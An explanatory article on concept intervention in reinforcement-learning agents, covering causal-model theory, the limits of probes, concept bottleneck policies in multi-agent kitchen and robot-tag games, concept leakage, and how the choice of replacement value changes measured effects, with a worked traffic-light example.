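# Replacing a reinforcement-learning agent's concept estimates to see what its behaviour depends on

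## Concepts, agents and interventions: the background

Concept intervention is a technique for finding out which information a reinforcement-learning agent depends on when it acts. It applies to agents whose neural networks compute intermediate numerical estimates of things people can name, such as where a teammate is standing, which way the teammate is facing, or whether a cooking pot is full. An experimenter overwrites one of these estimates while the agent runs, leaves the rest of the network alone, and compares the agent's reward with and without the intervention. If the reward falls sharply, the agent's behaviour probably depended on the estimate.

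A *concept* in this field is a feature of the environment, such as a teammate's position. The simulator that runs the environment holds the *true concept value* at every moment. The *concept estimate* is the agent's internal number for that feature. It may be wrong, and it is the only one of the three that the experimenter changes.

### What an agent's return leaves out

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error in an environment, usually a simulated one. At each time step it receives an *observation*, picks an *action* and gets back a number, the *reward*. It picks actions according to its *policy*, written π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action a for an observation o. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which is one complete run of the game. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network to increase the expected return.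 Nobody writes the strategy down, so people who want to know it have to work it out afterwards.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Cornell University, uses a standard model, the partially observable Markov game, to describe several agents sharing one environment. In each state, every agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which may cover only part of the state, and selects an action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). A transition function maps the state and all the agents' actions to the next state, and a reward function gives each agent a numerical reward. All agents receive the same reward in a fully cooperative game, but their rewards can differ in competitive games and social dilemmas. Since the next state depends on every agent's action, what one agent observes next depends partly on what the others have just done.

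One of the games in the thesis shows why the return is a poor guide to how agents work together. Two agents in a kitchen bring tomatoes to cooking pots and deliver soup. In a layout with ingredients and tools on both sides, one trained team divided the labour, with one agent carrying tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and made deliveries. In another team, the agents never coordinated, and each cooked on its own side. Both teams can complete the task, so the number of soups delivered may not show whether the agents coordinated. A shared reward also hides idleness, because an agent that stands still receives the same reward as its busy partner. Grupen also notes that learned behaviour can vary drastically with the random seed of the training run, so knowing how one team plays is little help in predicting how another will. Finding out how a team works together therefore requires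 watching many recorded games or looking inside the network.

### Why a probe does not settle the matter

The usual tool for looking inside a neural network is the *probe*. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them. If a probe could recover the teammate's position from a cook's activations with high accuracy, the activations would contain information about that position, but the cook might not use it to choose actions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the technique, counts this among its main limitations, because a probe can find a correlation between a representation and a property that plays no part in the network's predictions. Some of what a probe finds may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information,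 which earlier layers computed and later layers never use.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a very small network in which one unit encodes a value but has no influence on the output. The input is three whole numbers, i, j and k. The network's three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the value of the middle unit. For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, so an observer might well conclude, wrongly, that the network first adds i to j and then adds k. Overwriting the 5 with 50 leaves the output at 9, because the output doesn't depend on the first unit.

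Probes can also seem to detect a concept that is absent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on a representation that did not contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent, the level of chance. Accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe was using the main-task feature instead. Similarly, if two cooks tend to keep to opposite sides of a kitchen, a probe could predict the teammate's position from activations that encode only the agent's own.

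Networks differ in how much their behaviour depends on the information that probes can decode from them. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could decode many task variables from models that solve Sudoku grids, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but removing the directions the probes had found had weak effects, comparable with those of random controls. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a contrasting result for Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used nonlinear probes to decode the state of the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on that board. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that some of the features a probe relied on also drove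 the model's behaviour. Removing those features flipped the model's output far more often than removing the features that mattered only to the probe.

In each of these studies, the answer came from an intervention rather than from the probe's accuracy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, which causal experiments should then check. But intervening on a probed concept is awkward in an ordinary network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. They therefore built the concepts into the network from the start.

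### Observing a value and setting it

The reasoning behind such experiments comes from the theory of causation, which starts from the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a means of changing E. Philosophers and computer scientists make "in the right way" exact with a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that the model is meant to explain. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes. A *causal graph* shows the same model in less detail, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y.

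The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates interventions with a gas grill. The gas level equals the setting of the knob (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. With the gas connected, the knob at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 by outside means, regardless of the gas level. In the model, this intervention replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaves every other equation unchanged. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the flame, so the change can affect only variables downstream of it.

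Someone who only observed a flame of 1 on a working, ignited grill, without setting it, could infer that the knob was at 1, because the arrows into the flame would be intact and the effect gives information about its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the *do-operator* to distinguish observing a value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to x. In the standard example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. A storm is therefore more likely when an observer sees a low reading, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm.

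Pearl's operator defines what an intervention does to a model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward also sets out what a real process must be like to count as an intervention. On this *interventionist* account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, given the background circumstances. The intervention must take complete control of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as when the mere act of giving a patient a drug brings about recovery through a placebo effect. It also must not be caused by something that affects Y by such a route, which rules out an experimenter who watches the air pressure and moves the barometer needle to match. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except for any on the path that runs through X.

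Critics have long objected that this is circular, since an intervention is itself defined in causal terms. Woodward grants that the account cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal. He replies that an experimenter can know enough about how the intervention works without yet knowing whether X causes Y, and that otherwise nobody could learn anything from experiments. This reply applies especially well to neural networks, because the experimenter can read from the program exactly what depends on what.

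### One time step as a causal graph

The same kind of graph describes an agent that acts on concept estimates. Let sₜ be the state of the environment at time t. It produces the observation oₜ, from which the network computes a list of concept estimates ĉₜ. The *action head*, the part of the network that turns concept estimates into an action, then produces aₜ. The action and the state together determine the reward rₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁, where the cycle begins again:

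sₜ → oₜ → ĉₜ → aₜ → (rₜ, sₜ₊₁), with a further arrow straight from sₜ to (rₜ, sₜ₊₁).

That further arrow makes the graph resemble the one for the barometer, because the state is a common cause of the estimate and the reward. Suppose the estimate "the pot is full" is high shortly before a cook earns a reward. This would happen if the cook acted on the estimate, but it would also happen if the action head ignored it, since a full pot raises the estimate and brings the next delivery closer. Logs of undisturbed episodes are therefore not enough to tell whether the cook acts on the estimate, however many of them there are.

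A concept intervention replaces the equation for one estimate, say the j-th entry of ĉₜ, with a fixed *replacement value*, which cuts the arrow from oₜ into that entry. The other estimates at that step still come from the observation, so any change in the action and the reward must come through the overwritten estimate. In Grupen's definition, the estimate is overwritten at every step of the episode, so the effects accumulate. A different action leads to a different next state, which leads to different observations and different estimates of the other concepts.

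With two agents, the graph has two such chains, which start from the same state and both lead to the next one. Overwriting the first cook's estimate of the second cook's position changes neither where the second cook stands nor what the second cook observes at that step. One step later, though, the first cook may be in the wrong place, and the second cook will respond to that. The change in return therefore includes the second cook's reaction to the first cook's altered behaviour.

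Moving the second cook elsewhere in the simulator would be a different experiment, because it intervenes on the state and changes what is physically possible for both agents. Koh and colleagues stress this distinction for their models, which estimate the severity of arthritis from x-rays. Swelling might predict arthritis well without causing it, in which case inducing swelling in a patient would not affect the disease. A model could still rely on its estimate of swelling, and changing that estimate, which tests for causes inside the model, would then change the model's output.

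### What access to the network settles, and what it leaves open

Most causal research in medicine or economics has to deal with hidden confounding, where an unmeasured factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, people who take a drug may differ from those who do not in education or health insurance. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the drug at random. An experimenter with full access to a network does not need randomisation, because she can set a concept estimate directly, and no other factor, measured or unmeasured, then influences its value.

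Woodward's conditions hold almost by construction when the replacement value is a constant such as zero. They need more care when the replacement is the true concept value from the simulator, because the state then determines that value and also affects the reward directly. Comparing whole episodes with and without the replacement is still fair, but it now compares the network's estimate with the simulator's value instead of with a constant.

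A weak point of this method is that the overwritten variable may not represent the concept it is named after. An entry in the network is called "teammate's orientation" because it was trained to match the teammate's true orientation. According to Koh and colleagues, the validity of an intervention depends on how well the estimates match the true values, which they propose to check by measuring accuracy on data held back from training. Where accuracy is low, they would not expect interventions to give meaningful results. They also concede that a model that has learned an accidental correlation instead of the concept will pass this check if the held-back data contain the same correlation as the training data.

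A concept estimate may not represent the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept estimates back and found that they did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the inputs. An estimate can also contain information beyond its named concept, a problem known as *concept leakage*. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites several studies in which unwanted information passed through the concept layer. A fall in return after an intervention is therefore good evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on a particular estimate, but showing that it depends on its teammate's orientation, for example, takes separate evidence about what the estimate represents.

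### From x-rays to teams of agents

Researchers first train a network to estimate named concepts and to make its decision from those estimates alone. They then run the network, overwrite an estimate, let the change carry through to the decision, and compare the outcome with that of an undisturbed run.

Koh and colleagues gave the method its present form and named it the *concept bottleneck model*, though they credit the basic idea to work from 2009 on recognising faces and animals. They used supervised learning, in which a network learns to match the correct answers in a set of examples. One model estimated ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade knee x-rays; another estimated 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of bird. The researchers intervened chiefly to correct the model's mistakes, as a radiologist might after noticing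 that a supposed bone spur was an artefact of the image. On the x-rays, replacing two estimates with their true values cut the typical error (the root mean square error, on a severity scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a deep reinforcement learning workshop paper, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) applied the design to teams of learning agents, where the output is an action instead of a diagnosis. Koh and colleagues mostly supplied better information to see how much the answer improved, whereas Grupen and colleagues removed information to see whether the team's return fell. They argue that an agent can coordinate with a partner only if its actions depend on information about that partner. If the experimenter overwrites every estimate a cook has of its teammate and the two cooks still deliver soup at the same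 rate, Grupen and colleagues conclude that the cooks were not explicitly coordinating.

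## An agent that acts only on its concept estimates

In Grupen's test for coordination, an experimenter overwrites a cook's estimates of its teammate. The test is sound only if information about the teammate cannot affect the cook's actions except through those estimates. Each agent is therefore a *concept bottleneck policy*, a network that first computes its concept estimates and then chooses its action from those estimates alone.

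### From observation to action

Grupen's games take place on grids. An agent observes its own position, the direction it faces, and an image of the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. One part of the network, f, turns this observation o into a list of concept estimates ĉ. It processes the image and the position data separately, combines them in two further layers, and outputs the estimates through a final linear layer. The action head, h, receives ĉ and nothing else. It has two layers of its own and gives a probability to each of eight actions: stay put, move in one of four directions, turn left or right, or interact with an object. The whole policy is

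ĉ = f(o), π(a | o) = h(a | ĉ).

In the kitchens, the concepts are each agent's position and orientation, and whether it holds a tomato, a dish or soup; the pot's position, how many tomatoes are in it and how far they have cooked; and the positions of the loose tomatoes and dishes. The agent cannot observe all of these. A teammate three cells away is outside the image, for example, so the agent's estimate of the teammate's position has to be a guess.

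### Training with two losses

Reward alone gives the network no reason to use a particular entry of ĉ for the teammate's orientation. Labels provide the reason. At every time step the simulator supplies the true concept values c, and the training program stores them beside the observation, action and reward. The *concept loss* adds up the errors over all the concepts:

L_C(c, ĉ) = Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(cⱼ, ĉⱼ).

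Each term in L_C is the squared error, (cⱼ − ĉⱼ)², when the concept is a number such as a coordinate. For a yes-or-no concept, the term is the log loss, which is −ln ĉⱼ when the true answer is yes and −ln(1 − ĉⱼ) when it is no. If the teammate stands in column 4 and the agent estimates 3.5, the squared error is 0.25. If the pot is full and the agent estimates 0.8, the log loss is about 0.22. With only these two concepts, L_C would be about 0.25 + 0.22 = 0.47.

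The rest of the training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Grupen uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more probable when the rewards after it exceed what the network expected, and less probable when they fall short. Writing L_RL for its loss, the joint loss is

L = L_RL + λ L_C,

where λ sets the weight of accurate estimates relative to reward. The two terms train different parts of the network. L_C depends only on the estimates, so it adjusts f and has no direct bearing on h. L_RL adjusts h and, through it, f as well.

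Grupen kept the concept loss out of the reward to avoid driving agents away from states where their estimates are poor. PPO evaluates actions by the rewards that follow them, so rewarding accurate estimates would favour actions that lead to easily estimated states. For instance, a cook rewarded for accuracy might stay close to its teammate just to keep the teammate inside the 5-by-5 image, and an observer could easily mistake this for teamwork.

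To measure how much the labels reduce return, Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ between 0.01 and 10, for 25 million steps each, and averaged their return over 100 test episodes with each of five random seeds. The policies matched ordinary PPO up to λ = 0.5. Return declined above 0.75, and from λ = 5 it fell to zero in every environment except the basic kitchen, which has ingredients and tools on both sides. Agents trained with λ = 10 made no progress in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass items across a counter that separates them.

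Grupen's explanation is that when λ is large, the gradient of the concept loss is much larger than that of the reward loss. The gradient is the list of small weight changes that training computes at each update. This accounts for the harm to f, but the concept loss does not act on h directly. One possible reason h is harmed too is that the training settings limit the size of the gradient. If the limit applies to the whole network at once, a very large concept gradient shrinks the reward's share in every layer.

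The ordinary PPO in this comparison is the same network without the concept loss, so its narrow middle layer can encode anything. The match up to 0.5 therefore shows that tying the layer to named concepts does not reduce return. It does not show how a network without a narrow layer would have performed. Grupen also takes the match as evidence that the listed concepts are sufficient for the task. That inference is less secure, because a policy that encoded extra information in its concept estimates would also keep its return.

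A very small λ is also a problem because it barely penalises estimates that drift from their labels. Grupen advises searching for a value that gives accurate estimates with little loss of return, and uses 0.1 for the kitchen experiments.

### Two ways round the named concepts

A *residual path* is a route by which information reaches the action head without passing through the named concepts. Some designers include one because a hand-written list of concepts may omit something the task requires. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of agents with and without a residual path. Their strict version acts on concept estimates alone, while the other also gives the action head unlabelled numbers. In two-against-two games, the action head receives 23 of these alongside nine numbers that encode concepts.

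Such a path can hide what the agent depends on. If the unlabelled numbers include a teammate's position, an experimenter can overwrite the named estimate of that position and see no change in the agent's return, even though the agent uses the position constantly. Zabounidis and colleagues try to prevent this by *whitening*, which removes correlations between the entries of a layer over each batch of training data. They whiten only partially because thorough whitening made training unstable.

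Even complete whitening would remove only correlations, so unlabelled entries could still hold information about a concept. Suppose an opponent is to the left (−1), level (0) or to the right (+1) equally often. The square of that value is uncorrelated with the value itself, but it still shows whether the opponent is level. An unlabelled entry could hold the square, and whitening would not remove it.

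Concept leakage doesn't need a separate route, because the estimates themselves can carry the additional information. For example, when the pot is full, a cook's network might output 0.93 if the teammate is on the left and 0.97 if the teammate is on the right. Both round to the correct answer, so the estimate is 100 per cent accurate as a yes-or-no judgement. The log loss is about 0.07 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so with λ = 0.1 the difference adds only 0.004 to the joint loss. If knowing the teammate's side helps the cook deliver soup, the extra reward can easily outweigh that added loss.

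This cook would mislead an experimenter in two ways. Overwriting its estimate of "the pot is full" would also erase information about the teammate's side, so if that loss lowered the return, the experimenter would wrongly attribute the drop to the pot. Overwriting every estimate named after the teammate would leave that information in the pot estimate, so the cook might keep coordinating while the experimenter concluded that it did not.

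### Replacing estimates with true values

One way to look for leakage is to use the simulator to replace every concept estimate with its true value at every step. The 0.93 and the 0.97 then both become 1, which removes any extra information in the decimals and makes the concept values accurate. A large fall in return would mean that the agent had been relying on that extra information.

Grupen ran this test in Clean Up, a game in which agents gather apples that grow only if someone clears away pollution. Over 100 episodes with each of five seeds, return fell very slightly. Grupen concludes that there is some leakage, but that the agents mostly estimate the concepts they are supposed to.

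The result suggests that there is no gross leakage, but the measured change in return combines two opposite effects. Replacing the estimates with true values removes hidden information, which lowers return, and corrects ordinary mistakes, which should raise it. An agent that lost 12 points from the missing information and gained 10 from the corrections would show a fall of only 2. In Clean Up, the corrections could well raise return substantially, since agents observe only nearby cells and have to guess about the rest.

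The test can also err in the other direction. When an agent has no information about where a teammate is, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average position, near the middle of the map. An action head can learn to treat that value as a sign that the teammate is out of sight. Replacing the estimate with the true position removes that sign, so return may fall even though the estimate leaked only the agent's uncertainty.

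A leak is harder to catch when it duplicates a named concept. In the imagined kitchen, replacing the estimates with true values removes the teammate's side from the pot estimate but supplies the teammate's exact position in its proper entry. If the action head can use either, return stays the same and the leak goes unnoticed. This kind of leak spoils a test of coordination, because the agent still has information about the teammate after the experimenter overwrites the teammate's entries. The experimenter could look for the leak by overwriting those entries twice, once with all other estimates left alone and once with them set to their true values. A lower return in the second run would suggest that the other estimates had been supplying the missing information.

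The choice of game also limits the result. The agents in Clean Up have only four kinds of concept: the agents' positions, their orientations, the nearest pollution and the nearest apple. The kitchen policies, whose coordination the main experiments are meant to measure, have more concept entries in which other information could be hidden.

Grupen also compared the joint method described above, in which the reward can shape the estimates, with one that stops the reward's gradient at the concept layer. In the second method, f learns only from the labels, and h has to use whatever estimates f produces. Koh and colleagues had studied a similar scheme, which they called the *sequential* bottleneck, on x-rays and bird images. In the basic kitchen the two methods reached about the same return, which suggests that joint training was not increasing the reward by putting unlabelled information into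 the estimates.

The basic kitchen is a weak test, though, because each cook has its own supplies and can do well without knowing much about the other. Hidden information about the teammate would be of little use there. The estimates can also still carry hidden information when the gradient is stopped, because f's errors vary with the observation and an action head trained on the estimates can learn to exploit a regular pattern of errors.

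### Correcting mistakes on real robots

Zabounidis and colleagues replaced estimates with true values to repair agents that had stopped working outside the simulator. In their game of tag, one team of robots tries to reach a goal and the other defends it by tagging attackers that are close and straight ahead. Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep along the left side or the right side, or act at random. The defenders' concepts are whether an opponent is in tagging range, which strategy the attackers are following, which opponent to target, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent.

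The concept loss had a weight λ of 10 in this work, the value at which almost all of Grupen's policies failed. The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the rewards, the units of the concepts and the rest of the training set-up, so a value that suits one game is a poor guide to what will suit another.

In simulated games of two against two, the strict agents won 83 per cent of the time. The same agents, run on four small wheeled robots with no further training, won 5 of 20 episodes (25 per cent). When a program checked the concept estimates at every step and replaced the wrong ones with true values, the agents won 19 of 20 (95 per cent). This was the only statistically significant improvement from correction in the study.

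The action head was the same in both conditions and had never trained on real robots, yet the agent won nearly every game once the action head received the right inputs. The failures therefore came mainly from the part of the network that computes the estimates. Its root-mean-square error in orientation was about 18 degrees in simulation and 107 degrees on the robots. If the win rate had stayed at 25 per cent, the likely cause would have been the action head or something the five concepts leave out.

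The corrected robots did better than corrected agents in simulation, which won 84 per cent of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues think the real game is easier for defenders with good information because physical attackers move and turn more slowly than simulated ones.

They also corrected only some of the concepts, to see which mattered. These are the win rates of the strict agents in games of two against two:

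| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, strategy, target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation, position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All except strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |

On the robots, correcting orientation and position accounts for most of the recovery. The drop from 0.80 to 0.60 when range and target are also corrected is surprising. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections made the estimate of strategy worse, and that the robots with only orientation and position corrected collided more often with attackers, which made the attackers easier to tag. But the difference is four games in twenty, which could easily be due to chance.

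Correcting an agent's concept estimates can reveal what it depends on only where the agent is making mistakes. In the simulation column, the win rate was 0.84 whether or not orientation and position were corrected along with the other three concepts. But strict agents trained without those two concepts won only 23 per cent of simulated games, so the concepts were clearly essential. Correction had no effect because the estimates were already good. Removing the information, as Grupen does in the coordination tests, can reveal a dependence even in an agent that makes no mistakes.

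The version with a residual path did worse, winning 10 per cent of its games on the robots and none after correction. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the larger the residual path, the less a correction can achieve, but this result does not prove that the path defeats intervention. A drop from two wins in twenty to none is well within chance, and the two versions also differed in their concepts. The residual version had only range, strategy and target. When the researchers corrected just those three in the strict agents, which have no residual path, the win rate was hardly better, at 0.20.

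In simulation, the residual version won 51 per cent of games, against 23 per cent for strict agents with the same three concepts, so its unlabelled numbers probably carried useful information, perhaps rough estimates of orientation and position. On the robots, that information may well have been wrong, and there was no named entry in which to correct it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residual path, which would require giving both versions all five concepts.

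### Agents that need fewer labels

A simulator provides true concept values at every step of training, but images from a road camera would have to be labelled by hand, which is rarely practical for millions of images. Several newer designs reduce the need for labels, but each makes interventions harder to carry out or interpret.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) keeps human-named concepts but uses far fewer labels. The current policy collects observations, and the program keeps a random subset so that they are not all nearly identical. Several separately trained concept estimators then estimate the concepts in each observation, and the program requests labels for the observations on which they disagree most. The program trains f on these labels, then freezes it and trains the action head by PPO. The cycle then repeats with the improved policy, which reaches new situations.

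In five single-agent environments, including the Atari games Pong and Boxing, this approach achieved nearly the maximum reward with 300 to 5,000 labels. The comparison method, which labels every step, used 1 to 15 million. Freezing f also helps with interventions because, as with Grupen's stopped gradient, the reward cannot change the estimates to carry extra information.

To test interventions, Ye and colleagues changed each discrete concept estimate at random with probability 0.2, or added random noise to continuous ones, and then restored the true values one concept after another. Reward fell sharply with the noise and recovered as more concepts were restored. In DoorKey, a game in which the agent must unlock a door and go through it, correcting only the estimate of whether the door was open changed the agent's action. The experiment shows that the action heads respond to their named inputs.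 However, because the errors were artificial, it does not measure how much the agents' own mistakes reduce their reward.

The difficulty comes when a machine supplies the labels. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024, as the labeller. Agents trained on its labels achieved 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds, but less than 25 per cent in the other three environments. Later models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but wrong labels from any model cause a problem for interventions. In DoorKey, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, and the agent's estimates were wrong about as often. An action head trained on such estimates has learned what to do when GPT-4o would label the door open, whether or not it is open. Setting the estimate to the simulator's true value therefore gives the head an input that no longer means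 what it meant in training.

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the concepts somewhere else. Their method, CMQ, belongs to a family in which each agent i learns a value Qᵢ for each of its possible actions, an estimate of the return to come, and picks the action with the highest value. During training, a *mixing network* combines these into a value for the whole team, Q_tot. CMQ builds 16 "cooperation concepts" into the mixing network:

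Q_tot = Σₖ αₖ Q̂ₖ + b(s), with Q̂ₖ = p̂ₖ Q̃ₖ⁺ + (1 − p̂ₖ) Q̃ₖ⁻.

Here p̂ₖ is the estimated probability that concept k is present in the state s, and αₖ is the concept's weight. Q̃ₖ⁺ is a combination of the agents' values for when the concept is present, and Q̃ₖ⁻ is another combination for when it is absent. An experimenter who believes the concept is present can change p̂ₖ from 0.1 to 1, which makes Q̂ₖ equal to Q̃ₖ⁺.

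Overwriting p̂ₖ after training changes the team's estimated value, but it should not change what the agents do as long as the joint action with the highest Q_tot always consists of each agent's own best action. Ge and colleagues design the mixing network to meet this condition, and each agent finds its best action from Qᵢ without using the mixing network. The state also affects Q_tot through b(s) and the weights αₖ, which amounts to a residual path around the p̂ₖ.

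The names of the concepts are also uncertain. The loss Ge and colleagues state measures only the error in Q_tot, so no term compares a concept with a label. But they occasionally set p̂ₖ to a true concept value to practise interventions during training, and someone must have defined that value.

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the concepts inside the agents, where overwriting one can change an action. Each agent uses its history of observations and actions to compute between 8 and 24 *latent concepts* (concepts learned without labels), and derives its action values from them. The concepts are learned through reconstruction tasks. One network is trained to rebuild the agent's observation from its concepts, and another to rebuild the state of the whole game from all the agents' concepts. After training, the researchers measure how strongly each concept affects the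 reconstruction of each feature, such as an enemy's status, and link every feature to one concept. In one match of the strategy game StarCraft II, a concept linked to a particular enemy unit became active as the team began a counter-attack.

The drawback is that these concepts have no true values, so an experimenter cannot correct them, check their accuracy or use true values to look for leakage. Leakage has little meaning here anyway, because reconstruction encourages the concepts to retain as much of the observation as they can. The matching step also assigns each feature to a single concept even when several concepts affect it.

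Overwriting one agent's concept also has wider effects in Sun and colleagues' system than in Grupen's teams, because the system combines all the agents' concepts into a shared summary that influences every agent's action values. Changing a concept in one agent can therefore alter its teammates' actions in the same time step, before they have observed anything new. This makes it difficult to tell which agents' use of the information caused a change in return.

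They also let concepts affect the reward, which Grupen avoided. To encourage exploration, agents receive a bonus for reaching situations in which their next concepts are hard to predict, and this bonus fades during training. On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, the full method won more than 90 per cent of its games, while a version without the bonus levelled off at a much lower win rate.

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026), a single-author preprint, places the tightest restriction on what reaches the action head. The method takes an agent that has already learned to play Go on a 7-by-7 board, freezes the part of the network that processes the position, and sorts that part's outputs into 64 clusters of similar positions. A new action head then learns to play from the current cluster's number alone. That number carries six bits of information and has no decimal places that could carry more. In this form,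 an agent trained with PPO won 99 per cent of its games against the GnuGo program, about as many as before.

Go may suit such a coarse summary, but the same procedure on the Atari game Breakout produced agents no better than random ones. The Go results also need careful interpretation, because another agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, won 98 per cent of its games even though every position it met fell into a single cluster, which left its action head with no information about the board.

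The clusters have no names, and sorting the same data again from a different random start gives substantially different clusters. An experimenter can substitute another cluster number, which usually changes the move. But the number stands for the whole position, so the experimenter can't change one feature of the board, such as whether a group of stones is under threat, and keep the rest the same.

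## Choosing the value to put in

The action head needs a number in every entry of the concept layer, so an experimenter can't delete an estimate without putting another value in its place. The action head will then use that value to choose actions. The return may fall because the agent has lost information it was using, or because the new value misleads it.

The PyTorch Concepts library's documentation, *Intervention Strategies and Context Manager*, lists separate tools for replacing concept estimates with true values, constants and random samples. True values keep the agent well informed, but constants do not, and neither do random samples drawn without regard to the current situation.

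### A worked example

As an example, an agent plays a traffic-light game that lasts at most 10 steps. At each step the light is green or red with equal probability, regardless of its previous colour. Going on green gives a reward of 1, waiting gives 0, and going on red gives −3 and ends the episode. The agent's only concept estimate is the colour of the light, which it always gets right. Its action head goes when the estimate is "green" and waits when it is "red", so it earns 1 on half the steps on average, for an expected return of 5.

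If the experimenter writes "green" at every step, the agent always goes and earns an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1 per step. It reaches the second step only if the first light was green, the third only if the first two were, and so on, so the expected number of steps is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512, or about 2. The expected return is therefore about −2.0, and the effect on return is 5 − (−2.0) = 7.0. If she writes "red" instead, the agent waits for the whole episode and earns 0, an effect of 5.

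She could also choose the value by flipping a coin at every step. The agent goes on green a quarter of the time and on red a quarter of the time, so the average reward per step is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = −½. The episode continues after a step with probability ¾, so it lasts 1 + ¾ + … + (¾)⁹, or about 3.8, steps on average. The average return is therefore about −1.9, and the effect is 6.9. If she flips the coin once and keeps the result for the whole episode, the average return is halfway between −2.0 and 0, or −1.0, and the effect is only 6.0.

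The same kind of sum gives the other rows of this table:

| Value written | Return | Effect | What the experimenter finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True colour | 5.0 | 0 | Whether the agent's own mistakes cost it reward |
| Always "green" | −2.0 | 7.0 | What happens if it treats every light as green |
| Always "red" | 0 | 5.0 | What happens if it treats every light as red |
| Coin flip at each step | −1.9 | 6.9 | How it does when the estimate is unrelated to the light |
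| One coin flip per episode | −1.0 | 6.0 | The same, with an estimate that stays put |
| Opposite colour | −3.0 | 8.0 | How it does when the estimate is always wrong |
| True colour, reversed 10% of the time | 2.4 | 2.6 | How accurate the estimate has to be |

The agent is the same in every row, and its behaviour depends entirely on the light. An effect of 2.6 or 8.0 is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports what she replaced the estimate with.

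The mean is missing from the table because its effect depends on a detail of the action head. If the estimate is the probability that the light is green, its mean is 0.5, which this agent never produces because it is always certain. If the action head goes only when the probability is above 0.5, it will wait forever, giving an effect of 5. An action head that goes with a probability equal to the estimate will behave as it did under the coin flips, with an effect of 6.9.

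### What zero and the average stand for

Grupen gives zero as the simplest replacement value. What zero represents in the action head's input depends on the type of concept and how the network encodes it.

A coordinate of zero is usually a real place on the map. It is a corner if rows and columns are numbered from 0, and the centre if the program has rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. A cook whose estimate of its teammate's position is fixed at (0, 0) will act as if the teammate were always standing there. A cooking progress of zero for a pot would naturally mean that the food has not started to cook. In Zabounidis and colleagues' game of tag, an orientation of zero means that the opponent is straight ahead.

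For a yes-or-no concept, the network may store either a probability p or its *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)). Replacing the estimate for "my teammate is holding soup" with zero therefore gives the action head a firm "no" if the network stores probabilities, but even odds (p = ½) if it stores logits.

A network can represent orientation with four logits, one for each direction. To turn them into probabilities, a program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four. If all four logits are zero, each direction gets a probability of ¼. But if the network stores orientation as a single number from 0 to 3, zero means a definite direction, such as north.

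Grupen describes orientation in both ways, listing it as a scalar (a single number) among the concepts for the kitchens but replacing a set of four logits in a follow-up test. Grupen also describes the main experiment as intervening with a fixed orientation, which suggests one definite direction, but elsewhere writes only of masking out the concepts about a teammate. The difference matters because a cook that always takes its teammate to be facing north may do worse than one that has no information about the teammate's direction.

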